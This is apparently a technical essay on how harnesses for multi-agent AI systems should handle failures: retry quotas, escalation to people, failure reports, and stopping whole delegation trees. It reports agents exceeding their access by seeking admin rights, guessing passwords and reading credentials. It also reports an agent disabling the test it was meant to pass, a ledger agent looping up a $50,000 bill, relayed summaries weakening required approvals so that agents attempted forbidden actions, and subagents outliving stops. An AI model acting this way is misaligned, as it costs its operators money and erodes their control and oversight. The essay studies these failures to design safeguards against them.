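A restart limit for each task doesn't protect against a fault that affects every task. If 100 subagents are each allowed three restarts and a service they all need is down, the harness may make 300 useless restarts before it gives up.

The AWS libraries handle the equivalent problem with a shared retry quota. Each client starts with 500 credits. A retry uses 14 credits after a server error and 5 after a rate limit. A successful retry restores the credits it used, and a request that succeeds the first time adds one credit. When the credits run out, the client stops retrying and reports errors immediately, but it still sends new requests. During a complete outage, a client can therefore make only 35 retries after server errors.

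AWS says that the quota starts to drain when about 22% of requests fail. That figure follows if each attempt has an independent 22% chance of failing, so that most retries succeed. If some requests fail on all three attempts, each costs 28 credits, and the quota drains once they make up more than 1 in 29 requests, or about 3.4%. A shared limit of this kind therefore drains at a much lower failure rate when faults are persistent than when they are transient, which is what a supervisor needs.

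The AWS quota typically covers a single client, so 20 subagents running as separate processes each have their own 500 credits and can make 700 retries together. To limit restarts across a delegation tree, the harness would have to hold one quota for all the subagents. It could, for example, start with ten restarts and add one for every ten tasks that succeed. Over a long run, restarts would then add at most about one attempt for every ten successes. The cost of each restart still comes out of the task's own budget, so the tree may run out of money before it runs out of restarts.

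A circuit breaker is stricter, because it stops all calls to a service once errors pass a threshold. It usually also sends an occasional test request to see whether the service has recovered. The Amazon Builders' Library prefers a retry quota, because a circuit breaker gives the system a second mode of operation that is hard to test and can slow recovery considerably.

This objection carries less weight for agents. A web service that stays cut off for an extra minute turns away customers, while a delegation tree that waits an extra minute mostly just finishes later. A test request can also use far fewer resources than the work it protects. If the search service is down, the harness can query it once a minute and hold every subagent that needs it until it is back. The quota seems better for faults with no single cause, such as when several subagents fail for different reasons.

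### Stopping or waiting

Some systems set no limit on restarts. Wactorz is an open-source system for agents that run for months in homes, laboratories and factories, for example to turn on a lamp when a camera detects a person. A language model writes the Python code for each agent, and an OTP-style supervisor restarts any agent that crashes, with its saved data intact. After a run of crashes, the delay before each restart grows to minutes and then up to an hour, but the restarts continue. Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for this in *Wactorz*. When an agent crashes because another service is down, that service usually comes back. And if the supervisor gave up on the agent, nothing would restart it until a person spotted the problem.

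Wactorz makes an exception for code that doesn't compile. It reports the failure to the user and doesn't restart the agent. When code compiles but keeps failing at runtime, Wactorz sends the code and the error to a language model for repair. In the demonstration, a user asked for an agent that counted people and divided by zero when the count reached 10. The agent failed three times in four seconds, the model rewrote the code, and the count continued to 11 and 12.

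The repaired agent no longer divided by zero, although the user had asked it to. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge that a repair gets an agent running again but does not ensure that it still does what the user wanted. A repair is therefore closer to a new version of the task than to a restart, and after several repairs it is worth checking what the agent's code now does. The paper reports only this one run and gives no success rates for repairs.

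Restarting indefinitely suits Wactorz because a restart mostly means running a Python program again. At one restart an hour, a broken agent makes 24 attempts a day at almost no cost. At the same rate, a subagent that spends $2 on model calls before it fails would cost $48 a day, or $1,440 over 30 days, and its result might no longer be useful.

An agent that provides a continuing service, such as watching an inbox, can reasonably keep restarting with backoff indefinitely if restarts use few resources and are safe to repeat, and the failure is probably due to an outage elsewhere. The harness should still report that the agent is down, because hourly restarts can hide a permanent fault for weeks. Stopping is better for a task with an end, especially if each attempt uses many resources or has effects outside the sandbox. The authentication reviewer, for example, should stop after a few attempts.

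The two approaches also combine well. After three failed attempts, the harness can stop spending money on a task but keep the task and its last accepted checkpoint. If an outage caused the failures, the harness can send cheap test requests to find out when it has ended, then allow one more attempt.

### A loop that never crashes

A restart limit counts only failures that end an agent's run, so it misses retries within a run. Mandiant, Google's security company, describes a case of such retries in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). The fullest account is by Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026). It cites *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), a news report on Mandiant's findings.

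A global financial-services company gave an agent the job of resolving anomalies in its accounting ledger, with permission to read and change the billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 expensive API calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

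These figures work out to about $3.33 a call and more than four calls a second. The fault was persistent, since the tool would have rejected that value every time. But by this account the agent kept running, so a supervisor that counted restarts would have counted none.

OTP's kind of limit would have worked well here if the harness had applied it to failed attempts within the run. With a limit of ten failures in 60 seconds, and assuming each call was one failed attempt, the eleventh failure would have come in less than three seconds, at a cost of about $37. A short period would have been enough because the loop was as fast as a crashing program. A harness therefore needs to limit the rate of failures within a run as well as count the attempts at each task.

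Churchill recommends that the harness check limits on spending and call rate before every paid action. A cap of 200 calls would have kept the bill to about $670. Churchill also argues that an agent should stop and ask for help when it meets an error it can't resolve. That is good advice for the agent's instructions, but this agent had decided to keep trying, so the harness has to enforce the limit.

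An alert based on billing data would have come too late. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud records a model call within minutes, but that the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. An alert based on the call records would have come sooner, but at roughly $830 a minute, a five-minute delay would still have cost more than $4,000.

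## Passing failures upward, and when a person must decide

When a task has used up its restarts, the level above it has to try something other than running it again. In ordinary software, the next supervisor up follows a fixed rule, so it needs very little information about the failure. A parent model or a person needs much more, because they have to work out a response.

### Escalation in OTP and Akka

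When an OTP supervisor exceeds its restart limit, the supervisor above it either restarts the whole group or shuts down too. If the top supervisor shuts down, the application ends.

When a supervisor gives up, its parent receives hardly any information about the failure. According to Erlang's manual, the supervisor exits with the reason `shutdown`, whatever made its child crash. Erlang also counts `shutdown` as a normal exit, so a parent that lists the supervisor as a `transient` child won't restart it. To that parent, a group that has failed permanently looks the same as one that has finished its work.

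Akka is a library for building Java and Scala programs out of small components, called actors, that exchange messages. In its original version, a supervisor has four possible responses to a failure, which Akka's *Supervision and Monitoring* lists:

- Resume the child with its state intact.
- Restart the child with its state cleared.
- Stop the child permanently.
- Escalate, which makes the supervisor itself fail.

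The programmer writes a function that chooses a response based on the type of error. A supervisor can therefore restart a child after a familiar error and escalate an unfamiliar one immediately, without first using up any restarts. If a failure reaches the top unhandled, the whole system shuts down.

All four responses have equivalents for subagents. Resuming means continuing the old conversation, restarting means beginning with a fresh context, and stopping means doing without the result. Escalation is harder to adapt, because a parent model can rarely choose a response from the type of error alone.

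### What a failure report should contain

Suppose the verifier for finding A in the code review can't log in to a test server. A useful report might look like this:

```
Status           STOP: no exploit test until someone unlocks the account
Task             T-14, verify finding A (original wording attached)
Attempts         3 of 3, each from a fresh context
Blocker          test server rejects the login: "account locked"
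Evidence         server log and test output from each attempt
Side effects     repeated logins locked the shared test account
Work so far      read the code and found the flaw; exploit not run
Decision needed  unlock the account, or accept finding A as unverified
If no answer     list finding A as unverified
```

The side effects matter most here because a parent that received only "login failed" might start another verifier, which would also fail and could keep the account locked for everyone else.

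The harness should fill in as much of the report as it can from its own records, including the task, the number of attempts and the log of actions. The model can then describe the blocker and the decision it needs. A sample handoff between coding agents in *Handoff Debt* (2026) similarly lists the changed files and the latest test result separately from the previous agent's notes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends quoting the original goal word for word and labelling the agent's proposals as suggestions, so that nobody mistakes them for decisions.

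Agents often don't ask for help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable programming tasks and added twelve kinds of obstacle, such as making the source code read-only. When a task needed outside help, agents saw enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, usually early. But in about a third of the runs they continued until they had used all 80 permitted steps. One agent kept trying to write to a read-only folder, tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the test it was supposed to pass.

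Giving agents a tool for handing problems to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%, but also led to a few premature handoffs. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool, Chen and colleagues added a fixed rule to the harness that told the model to review the remaining work once the evidence appeared. After the researchers removed the obstacle, the model's success rate was 21.8% with the rule and 7.6% without it.

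When the agents asked for help, they almost always named the obstacle and the help they needed. But 35.7% of their requests gave only a partial account of the agent's progress and what it had tested. A harness could add much of that information from its own records.

### Retry, patch, then replan

Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes a harness in which a planner lays out the task as a fixed graph of steps, such as reading two files, finding the cause of a bug and writing a fix. When a step fails, the harness goes through three levels of recovery:

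1. It retries the step unchanged, which suits timeouts and other transient faults.
2. It patches the step's configuration, for example after an authorisation error.
3. It asks the planner for a new version of the whole graph.

A counter for each step moves from `pristine` to `retried` to `patched`. The harness rejects a patch until it has retried the step, and it rejects a new plan until it has patched every failed step. A model can help diagnose the fault, but it can't skip a level. Wei worries that a model left to choose may retry forever or discard a whole plan because of one timeout.

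Wei has not tested the design. The paper describes an experiment with 50 tasks and seven versions of an agent system, but reports no results. It does include a proof sketch that every step eventually ends if time and retries are limited. The proof covers only one version of the plan, so a harness would also need to limit the number of new plans.

The counter can also waste attempts. Wei gives a missing dependency as a reason to replan, since retrying can't add something the planner left out. But the counter still requires a retry and a patch first. If each attempt takes ten minutes and costs $2, three retries and one patched attempt would waste 40 minutes and $8 on a fault that was clear from the first error. A forced retry could also repeat an email or a payment. Wei gives steps with side effects smaller retry budgets, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

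### A stronger model after a second failure

In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) escalate work to more capable models. Each job follows these steps:

1. The cheapest model that could plausibly do the job makes the first attempt.
2. A model one tier up reviews the result.
3. If the work fails the review, the worker tries again with feedback.
4. If it fails again, the job moves up one tier.
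5. At the top is a person, who handles only certain kinds of decision.

Once a stronger model has found a method that works, cheaper models can do similar jobs with that method in their instructions.

Nijkamp and colleagues at Salesforce tested this in one ten-day project. The agent reproduced a published result in reinforcement learning, with a person checking in once a day. It used 403 sessions with the routine model and 35 with the stronger one. The project record lists 25 escalations and nine decisions reserved for the person. The researchers call the project an existence proof, and they did not run a version without the escalation rule for comparison.

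One episode suggests that a higher level can help by giving better directions. Three worker sessions had left a training run at 958 seconds per step, with no diagnosis. The model in charge then wrote six hypotheses and gave a worker new directions every half hour, and the time per step fell to 180 seconds within one session.

A stronger model may also try a different approach. *LEASH* (2026) describes a weaker agent that got stuck trying to standardise fonts through an unresponsive macro menu. After 11 steps, the system handed the task to a stronger agent, which wrote a short program instead and finished the job. The example is hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often a handoff helps.

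Moving a task to a stronger model makes sense when the first one lacked the ability to do it, but a stronger model won't unlock an account or end an outage. A harness that counted failures without checking their causes would send tasks blocked by these problems to a more expensive model, which would fail for the same reason.

### From worker to lead to reviewer to person

Zhu's design classifies the fault before deciding where to send it. A transient fault can be retried at the same level. A deterministic fault (Zhu's term for a persistent one), such as a missing permission, goes up immediately. A systemic fault, which affects several groups of agents, triggers an organisation-wide circuit breaker.

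Problems normally go from a temporary worker to its specialist lead, then to a review domain and finally to a person. Each message contains a claim, the evidence for it, a level of confidence and the cost so far. It also has a type, such as `BLOCK` for work that can't continue or `FLAG` for a suspected problem.

In the code review, the verifier would send a `BLOCK` message about the locked account to the authentication reviewer, which acts as its lead. If the lead can't fix the problem, the case goes to a separate reviewing agent. This agent is inactive until a case arrives, and then sees only the material it needs. It checks the evidence before considering the proposed fix. A change that is hard to reverse needs a second approval from either another reviewer, a fixed program, or a person.

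Zhu also includes monitoring agents that can read widely, flag problems and halt a task, but can't change the work. They send their concerns to the reviewing agent, so a faulty lead can't block them.

Zhu has published no performance figures from the small tests of the prototype. Zhu predicts that the extra checking will find more defects in high-stakes work but may not be worthwhile in routine work. Of the three designs, this one has the most sensible first step, because the type of fault determines whether another attempt could help. But it depends on classifying the fault correctly, and an error message doesn't always make that possible.

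### When a failure should skip a level

Passing a failure up one level at a time is a good default. The parent agent usually has more information about the task than anyone above it, and it can solve some problems without interrupting a person. But this works only if the next level can help and can be trusted. The table shows where different failures should go first.

| Failure | First recipient |
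|---|---|
| Timeout or brief server error | The harness, which retries the request |
| Unclear or wrong instructions | The parent |
| Missing permission | The nearest agent above that can grant it, or a person if none can |
| Irreversible harm, done or about to happen | A person, while the harness pauses the work |
| Suspected compromise | A person, without relying on any agent that may be affected |
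| Fault in the parent | The grandparent or a person |

The harness can often determine who should handle a permission problem without using a model. If no subagent can have more authority than its parent, and the root agent lacks access to the production server, then no agent in the tree can grant that access, and the harness can send the request directly to a person. Passing it through other models first would only delay it and risk garbling it.

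Parent agents cause failures often enough that reports of those failures need a separate route. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that planning and coordinating agents caused 18–29% of failures in the multi-agent systems it examined. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found coordination failures in 1,702 traces, and in 1,379 of these a moderator, supervisor or similar step chose badly, failed to resolve a conflict or made an error worse. If a parent is the only agent that receives failure reports, reports of the failures it causes go only to it.

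A possible compromise shouldn't be reported through the parent, since a hijacked subagent's report may hijack the parent too. The harness should raise the alarm from evidence it can observe, such as an attempt to read protected credentials. Agents may also make such attempts when they aren't under attack. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, some stuck agents guessed passwords or read protected credentials, and every detected unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence to ask for help.

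Agents that the report skips still need to know that the task is on hold, unless they may be compromised. A parent that doesn't know this may keep waiting for the result or start a replacement.

### How summaries lose bad news

A failure report can reach the top of the tree and still have no effect if each summary along the way makes the failure sound less serious. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated office tasks. In one example, a reviewing agent found that a document needed security approval before anyone could send it outside the company. The next message called the approval "a formality", and the agent that received this message tried to send the document.

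In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, the reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle. When the harness passed on the original record, the obstacle always stayed in force and no agent took a forbidden action. The results were much worse when a model rewrote the message.

| How the message changed | Obstacle no longer in force | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Original record passed on | 0% | 0% |
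| Several rounds of compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Responsibility left to someone else | 76.7% | 60.8% |

In a separate comparison, a light summary weakened the description of the obstacle in 25% of cases but led to no forbidden actions, so a team that checked only the final action would have missed the problem. If two summaries each weakened warnings at that rate, independently of each other, only 56% of warnings would pass through both without being weakened.

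The wording of a report can largely prevent this. Sun and colleagues took 64 damaged messages and restored four facts: that work must stop, what has to happen first, who can resolve the problem and what to do instead. Over two runs per message, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In another test, adding only an explicit stop label also brought them to zero, while adding only the missing requirement left them at 73.4%. The setup favored the label, because agents were told not to stop for a mere caveat. Still, a clear label such as `STOP` takes up almost no space.

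Ordinary software can lose information too. In the original version of Akka, when a supervisor escalates a failure, it fails with the same error as its child. According to Akka's *Fault Tolerance*, a failure in the newer version can travel up through several actors, but by default only the immediate parent receives the original error. This keeps a component's internal details private, which is usually an advantage in ordinary software, but a person deciding whether to unlock an account needs those details.

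### A separate record, and who may contact the user

A harness can keep failures from getting lost on the way to the user by recording each one where it happens, in a log that agents can't edit. The root agent can still write the summary, but the harness adds its own list of unresolved failures, with links to the original reports. If the authentication reviewer leaves out the failed check of finding A, the user still sees it in that list.

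Recording failures where they occur is important, because otherwise each level may rely on another to do it. By default, the original version of Akka logs failures except those it escalates, which a higher level is expected to handle and possibly log. In an agent tree, that higher level may be a model that classifies the failure as unimportant and doesn't report it.

The full log would be too long for most people to read, so the harness should show only unresolved failures and serious warnings. Nijkamp and colleagues use a similar rule. Each level of their system normally passes up a compressed summary, but escalations and decisions to stop an experiment go up uncompressed.

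A separate channel could cause trouble if subagents could write anything in it. For example, a subagent that has read a malicious page could ask the user for a password or send a stream of false alarms. In Springdrift, Brady doesn't let subagents question the user. They can only return a result to the agent that started them, which prevents them from hijacking the conversation.

However, users can still learn of failures under Brady's rule. Springdrift records every model call, tool use and delegation in a separate log. If a subagent's tools returned errors, the software also adds a warning to the subagent's result to show the main agent that it may be unreliable. Neither the log nor the warning depends on the subagent reporting its own problems.

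It therefore makes sense to ban free-form questions from subagents but let the harness send alerts in a fixed format. An alert could name the task, the type of failure and the action that triggered it. If the alert includes the subagent's own words, the harness should mark them as untrusted and keep them away from the approval button.

### How many cases reach a person

If subagents fail independently, a few levels of recovery can handle most failures. Suppose a tree has N subagents, a share f of them have a failure they can't resolve, and each of n levels above resolves a share r of the cases it receives. The number that reaches a person is then, on average:

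```
N × f × (1 − r)^n
```

With 1,000 subagents, 2% unresolved failures and two levels that each resolve 80%, this gives:

```
1,000 × 0.02 = 20 failures
20 × 0.20    = 4 left after the first level
4 × 0.20     = 0.8 left after the second level
```

The chance of three or more cases is about 5%. But if each level resolves 60% of problems instead of 80%, the average rises from 0.8 to 3.2. A level that wrongly reports a problem as solved also reduces the number of cases, so a short queue doesn't prove that recovery is working.

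A shared outage violates the assumption that failures are independent. If a service that 300 subagents need goes down, neither level can fix it, and all 300 cases may reach the person within minutes. At five minutes each, the person would need 25 hours to read them. Even if this happened in only one run out of 100, it would add an average of three cases per run, compared with 0.8 from ordinary failures.

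The harness should group failures that have the same likely cause, such as those with the same service and error code. If 300 tasks were waiting for the search service, the person would see one alert with the service's name, the number of tasks waiting, and a few examples.

Grouping works less well for approvals. Fifty "access denied" errors may involve fifty different files, and a person who approves one request may not want to approve the rest. The harness can show the requests together, but each approval should cover only the actions the person has seen.

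Even without an outage, escalations can fill a person's workday. The ten-day project that Nijkamp and colleagues describe averaged 2.5 escalations a day. Someone overseeing 20 similar projects would get 50 a day, and handling them at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours.

Deciding whether to ask a person involves the same kind of comparison as deciding whether to restart a subagent. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the expected harm from a mistake against the person's time. This works only if the agent accurately estimates its chance of being wrong, since it will keep decisions it should pass on if it is overconfident and ask too often if it is underconfident. Training on worked examples brought a model close to the best possible decisions, including in subject areas it hadn't trained on. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) likewise found that the benefit of passing work to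 a stronger model depends on accurate confidence estimates, though its evidence comes mainly from simulations.

Frequent questions can also point to a problem elsewhere. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, suggests tracking how often agents decline to decide. A high rate may mean that they lack a tool, that a policy is unclear or that the limits on what they can decide alone are badly set.

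### When nobody answers

Under OpenAI's rule for unattended Codex runs, an unapproved action fails and the parent agent gets the error. This is a safe default because silence doesn't count as permission. But the parent may treat the refusal as an obstacle and try to do the same thing another way, so the error should make clear that nobody has approved the action, that the agents must not work around the refusal, and which other work can continue.

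How long a step should wait for a person depends on when someone will next be available. In Wei's design, a step that waits too long ends as `cancelled`. This keeps the program from waiting forever, but if the limit is an hour and the person checks in once a day, most questions will expire unanswered. Saving the task and releasing its slot is better, because the wait then doesn't hold up other subagents. When the answer arrives, the harness should check that the situation hasn't changed before acting on the answer.

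Some questions can have a default answer. In one of CHAP's examples, a customer has two active orders but mentions cancelling only one. The support agent asks a person to choose from a list of answers, and uses a default if nobody replies in time. A safe default would be to leave the unmentioned order alone, since the customer can still cancel it later.

A person can also answer some questions in advance. Nijkamp and colleagues keep the person's past answers as standing decisions, which the agent reads each time it starts work. This avoids repeated questions, but an old answer may not fit a new situation, so each should have a stated scope and expiry.

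Zhu's rule for when people are offline is stricter. Only reversible work of a kind that someone has already approved can continue, while riskier decisions wait or stop the task. In the code review, the other reviewers could keep reading code overnight, and the report could list finding A as unverified. Deploying a fix to the production server would have to wait for someone to approve it.

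## Stopping a whole tree of agents

When a failure reaches a person, the right decision is sometimes to end the whole task. A delegation tree may include dozens of agents, some of them about to start others, along with the scripts and test servers they have launched. A complete stop has to do five things:

- prevent new subagents from starting
- end every running descendant
- end the programs those agents started
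- record any outside action whose outcome is unknown, such as a payment request without a reply
- keep the logs, reports and workspaces so that someone can work out what happened

### Why new spawns have to stop first

Suppose a user stops the code review just as the authentication reviewer is about to start a verifier, and the harness begins by listing the running subagents:

```
0.0 s   harness lists three reviewers to stop
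0.1 s   authentication reviewer starts verifier A
0.2 s   harness stops the three reviewers
0.3 s   verifier A is still running, without a parent
```

If a harness lists the agents in a tree and then stops each one, it can miss a subagent that starts after the list is made. That subagent becomes an orphan when its parent is stopped. Making a second list might not help, because the orphan could have started a subagent of its own by then. If the harness blocks spawning before it makes the first list, no new agents can start, so the list can only get shorter.

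The block also has to cover queues and restarts. If eight subagents are running and 12 are waiting, stopping the eight frees their slots, and eight of the waiting ones start. A supervisor might treat the stopped agents as crashed and restart them.

A stop can easily miss subagents that are still starting. Traut's *Fix /review interrupt and TUI exit wedges* describes a bug in Codex's `/review` command, which starts a subagent to review code. If the user interrupted the command while the subagent was starting, Codex didn't respond until startup had finished, so it could keep building the subagent's session and leave the interface stuck. To prevent this, a harness can check for a stop and register the new subagent in one uninterruptible step, so that every subagent is either registered or never starts.

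A sensible order is therefore:

1. Block new spawns, restarts and queued work throughout the tree.
2. Make no more model calls for any agent in it.
3. Ask running tools to finish or cancel, and wait for a short, fixed time.
4. Force any remaining programs to end.
5. Check what is still running, and record actions with unknown outcomes.
6. Tell the user what stopped and what didn't.

The second step works even on an agent stuck in a loop, because the harness makes the model calls and can stop making them. But the user needs a command that goes straight to the harness. In June, OpenAI advised Codex users to ask Codex to stop a running subagent, which works only if the model carries out the request.

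### How OTP shuts down a tree

An OTP supervisor stops its children in reverse start order, so a process that relies on an earlier one stops before the one it relies on. The supervisor asks each worker to shut down and waits up to five seconds by default. If the worker is still running after that, the supervisor kills it. For a worker with nothing to clean up, a programmer can choose `brutal_kill`, which skips the wait.

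A child that is itself a supervisor gets unlimited time to shut down, because it has to stop its own children first. Erlang's manual warns that with a shorter limit, the parent may kill the child supervisor after that supervisor has cut its links to its children but before it has stopped them. The children would then keep running as orphans.

Giving agents unlimited time to stop is risky, since one hung tool could hold up the whole shutdown. A harness that keeps its own list of subagents can instead end each one directly and set one deadline for the whole tree.

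The reverse order also matters less for agents. Subagents that work independently can stop at the same time, as children do under OTP's `simple_one_for_one` strategy, which is for many copies of the same process. With the default wait of five seconds, stopping 20 hung workers takes 100 seconds one by one but only five in parallel. An agent that runs a test server for the others should still stop last.

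According to the manual, a process also shouldn't stop its own supervisor, because the supervisor would wait for the process to exit while the process waited for the supervisor to finish stopping. A subagent with a tool for stopping its own tree could get stuck in the same way, so the tool should pass on the request and return immediately.

OTP can also shut down a group once its work is done. If a programmer sets `auto_shutdown` to `any_significant`, the supervisor stops the remaining children when any child marked as significant finishes. This would suit three subagents looking for the cause of the same bug, as long as the harness checks the first answer before it stops the other two.

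### Tasks that can't end before their children

Structured concurrency prevents orphans by not letting a task end while any task it started is still running. Nathaniel J. Smith argued for it in a 2018 essay, *Notes on structured concurrency*. In many languages, a function can start a background task and return with no indication to its caller that the task is still running. Smith compared this to `goto`, a jump instruction that most programmers gave up because it made programs hard to follow.

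In Trio, Smith's Python library, a program starts background tasks inside a block called a nursery, and it can't leave the block until all of them have ended. If one task fails, Trio cancels the others, waits for them to end and then passes the error up. With agents, the authentication reviewer's work would look like this:

```
open nursery
    start verifier A
    start verifier B
close nursery          (waits until both verifiers have ended)
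write report
```

Kotlin adopted structured concurrency in 2018, Swift in 2021 and Python's standard library in 2022. Java added it as a preview feature in 2023. Once a task in a group has failed, Python's version also blocks new tasks from joining the group before it waits for the existing ones to end.

Under the rule, nothing below a parent in a delegation tree is still running once the parent has delivered its final report. The rule doesn't guarantee a quick stop, because cancellation in these languages is generally a request, and a task that ignores it keeps its parent waiting. A harness therefore also needs forced termination, as in OTP.

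Some agents, such as one that watches an inbox, should outlast the agent that requested them. Smith's design allows this by letting a function start a task in a nursery that belongs to its caller. A harness could similarly attach the inbox agent to the root agent, so that stopping the root still stops the inbox agent.

### What OpenClaw and Claude Code stop

According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, stopping a parent's run cancels all its descendants and prevents queued batch subagents from starting. If some cancellations fail, OpenClaw reports an error, and the `/stop` command shows how many subagents stopped and how many failed to stop. Results from subagents that had already finished remain available. Resetting a conversation also cancels its unfinished subagents. If that fails, OpenClaw keeps the conversation so the user can inspect the remaining tasks and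 try again.

In OpenClaw, which agents stop depends on the command. `/stop` also stops the child tree, but calling `chat.abort` without naming a run stops only the parent. Children also keep running if their parent finishes or times out. There may be many of them if the concurrency limit of eight applies to each agent that starts subagents, as one documentation page describes, but OpenClaw's page on nesting describes the limit as global.

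In an interactive Claude Code session, a subagent waits for its own background subagents before it finishes, as structured concurrency requires. But when a program runs Claude Code through `claude -p` or the Agent SDK and the fork mode setting is off, nested subagents start in the background and can outlast the subagent that started them. According to Anthropic, they then report to the main conversation rather than to that subagent.

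If Claude stops a Claude Code subagent, a later message from Claude can start it again. If the user stops the subagent, Claude Code rejects such messages until the user resumes it.

Claude Code can stop automatically at a spending cap set with `--max-budget-usd`, but until July 2026 reaching the cap didn't stop background subagents. Anthropic fixed this on 21 July, according to NewReleases' *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.217*. Claude Code now refuses to start new subagents at the cap and halts the background agents already running. Subagents had run in the background by default since 1 July, so for up to three weeks the cap may have failed to stop most of the subagents in a typical session. The same release fixed a bug that sometimes made background shell commands impossible to stop.

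For agents that run on Anthropic's servers, an interrupt sent through Anthropic's API stops every thread in the session that isn't archived, unless the caller names one thread.

### What Codex stops

Shi found in *Codex Source Dive (III)* that all the agents in a Codex tree share one control object, which can list, message and interrupt them. An interrupt cancels only the active turn of the agent it names, while archiving or deleting can apply to all its descendants. The `interrupt_agent` action in OpenAI's API likewise stops one agent's turn and keeps its context, so the agent can take on more work later. After interrupting a parent, it helps to list the agents to see which descendants are still active.

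Pressing Ctrl+C in Codex leaves background terminals running. friel-openai explains in *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop* that developers didn't expect an interrupt to shut down their local servers. A separate command, `/stop`, ends these terminals. Keeping terminals running is convenient in everyday use, but in an emergency the user has to remember both commands.

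Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists two fixes OpenAI made to the timing of stops this autumn. The one on 29 October resolved conflicts between threads that were starting and shutting down, and the one on 13 November prevented a delayed abort from interrupting a later turn. A stop command should therefore identify the run it is meant for, so that it doesn't end a different run if it arrives late.

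Quitting the Codex app doesn't necessarily end a task. After an update on 31 October, the app began asking users who reopened it whether to resume interrupted local chats. Since 10 November, it has automatically resumed eligible chats that were active in the past 24 hours and belong to the same account. That helps after a crash, but someone who quit the app to stop a runaway agent could restart the agent by reopening the app. OpenClaw also resumes interrupted subagents after a restart, but it treats an explicit stop as final.

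### What a tree-based stop misses

A harness can stop every agent in its tree and still leave work running elsewhere.

| What keeps running | Why the stop misses it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Detached program | It no longer depends on the command that started it | Run each agent's programs in a group that the harness can kill |
| Tool server | It isn't an agent, so it isn't in the tree | Record which subagent it serves and end both together |
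| Scheduled job | It hasn't started yet | Keep a list of scheduled jobs and cancel them |
| Job on another service | It runs on someone else's computers | Cancel it there, and set a maximum running time when it starts |
| Agent in another process | The stop request may not reach it | Keep the request in storage that every process checks |

Tool servers are programs that connect an agent to a service such as GitHub. In a forum post, *STDIO MCP Servers (Docker cmd) per sub-agent never release*, a Codex user reported that each subagent started its own set of servers, which kept running until Codex exited. A long session could leave up to 100 running. In April, Vaughan (2026) estimated in *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* that 20 subagents with three servers each would leave 120 processes using about 4.2 GB of memory.

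On Unix-like systems, a harness can put a command and the programs it starts in one process group, then end them all with a single signal. NewReleases' *openai/codex rust-v0.57.0* lists a change that made Codex kill the whole group when a shell command times out. But a program can leave its process group, as many background services do when they start.

Linux control groups are harder to escape, because a new process starts in its parent's group and stays there unless a program with enough permission moves it. Since 2021, Linux has been able to kill all the processes in a control group at once, including any that are starting other processes at that moment. Running the agent's programs in a container gives similar protection.

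Scheduled jobs can start after the stop seems complete. OpenAI lets developers schedule automations that create a new agent session for each run. If an agent has scheduled a run for tomorrow morning, killing every process today won't prevent that run.

Stop requests can also go to the wrong process. *Interrupt and Resume*, from the agent-building framework Helix Agents, describes an older version that could interrupt an agent only from the process running it and returned an error for requests from any other process. Version 7 saves the request in shared storage instead.

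### Expiring credentials and leases

Most of these remedies require the harness to find the escaped work. An expiring credential limits what that work can do even if nobody finds it. If a subagent's access to a database lasts ten minutes, a program it left behind can use that access for at most ten minutes.

A lease is a permission that ends unless someone keeps renewing it. The harness renews it while the tree should be running, and to stop the tree, it stops renewing. This works even if the harness crashes or loses its network connection. If a lease lasts L seconds and the harness renews it every r seconds, then:

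```
longest time until access ends after the last renewal = L
shortest interruption that could end healthy work     = L − r
```

With a 60-second lease and a renewal every 20 seconds, access ends within a minute of a stop, and healthy agents can survive an interruption of up to 40 seconds. Shorter leases stop a tree faster but make brief network problems more disruptive. The agent that kept trying to correct a ledger record was spending roughly $830 a minute, so even a one-minute delay can be expensive.

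The service that provides access should check the lease, because a faulty program may not check it. The agent shouldn't be able to create new credentials, or it could leave a program with access that outlasts the lease. Each tree needs its own credentials, so that revoking them doesn't interrupt anyone else's work.

An expired lease blocks new requests but doesn't cancel those a service has already accepted. If a subagent has started a 12-hour job on rented servers, the job may continue and run up charges after the subagent loses access, so such jobs need their own maximum running time.

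### Whether to let the current step finish

Stopping immediately limits further harm but can leave work half finished. If the harness kills a program in the middle of a database transaction, the database normally undoes the partial change, but if the program was making 50 separate changes, the ones it had already made stay in effect. Half-finished edits in an isolated workspace matter less, because the harness can set them aside.

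How long to wait depends on what each extra second costs. If the tree causes losses of c dollars a second, and an immediate stop has a probability p of leaving damage that costs D to repair, a wait of g seconds is worthwhile only if:

```
c × g < p × D
```

At $830 a minute, the ledger agent was costing about $14 a second. With a 10% chance of damage that costs $2,000 to repair, waiting is worthwhile for up to about 14 seconds. This assumes the wait prevents the damage, so the limit is lower if the step might not finish in time.

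If there are signs that an attacker controls an agent, the harness should stop it without a grace period, since the attacker could use that time. Otherwise, the grace period should cover only the current tool call. If the harness instead prompts the model to clean up, the model may take new actions that also need stopping.

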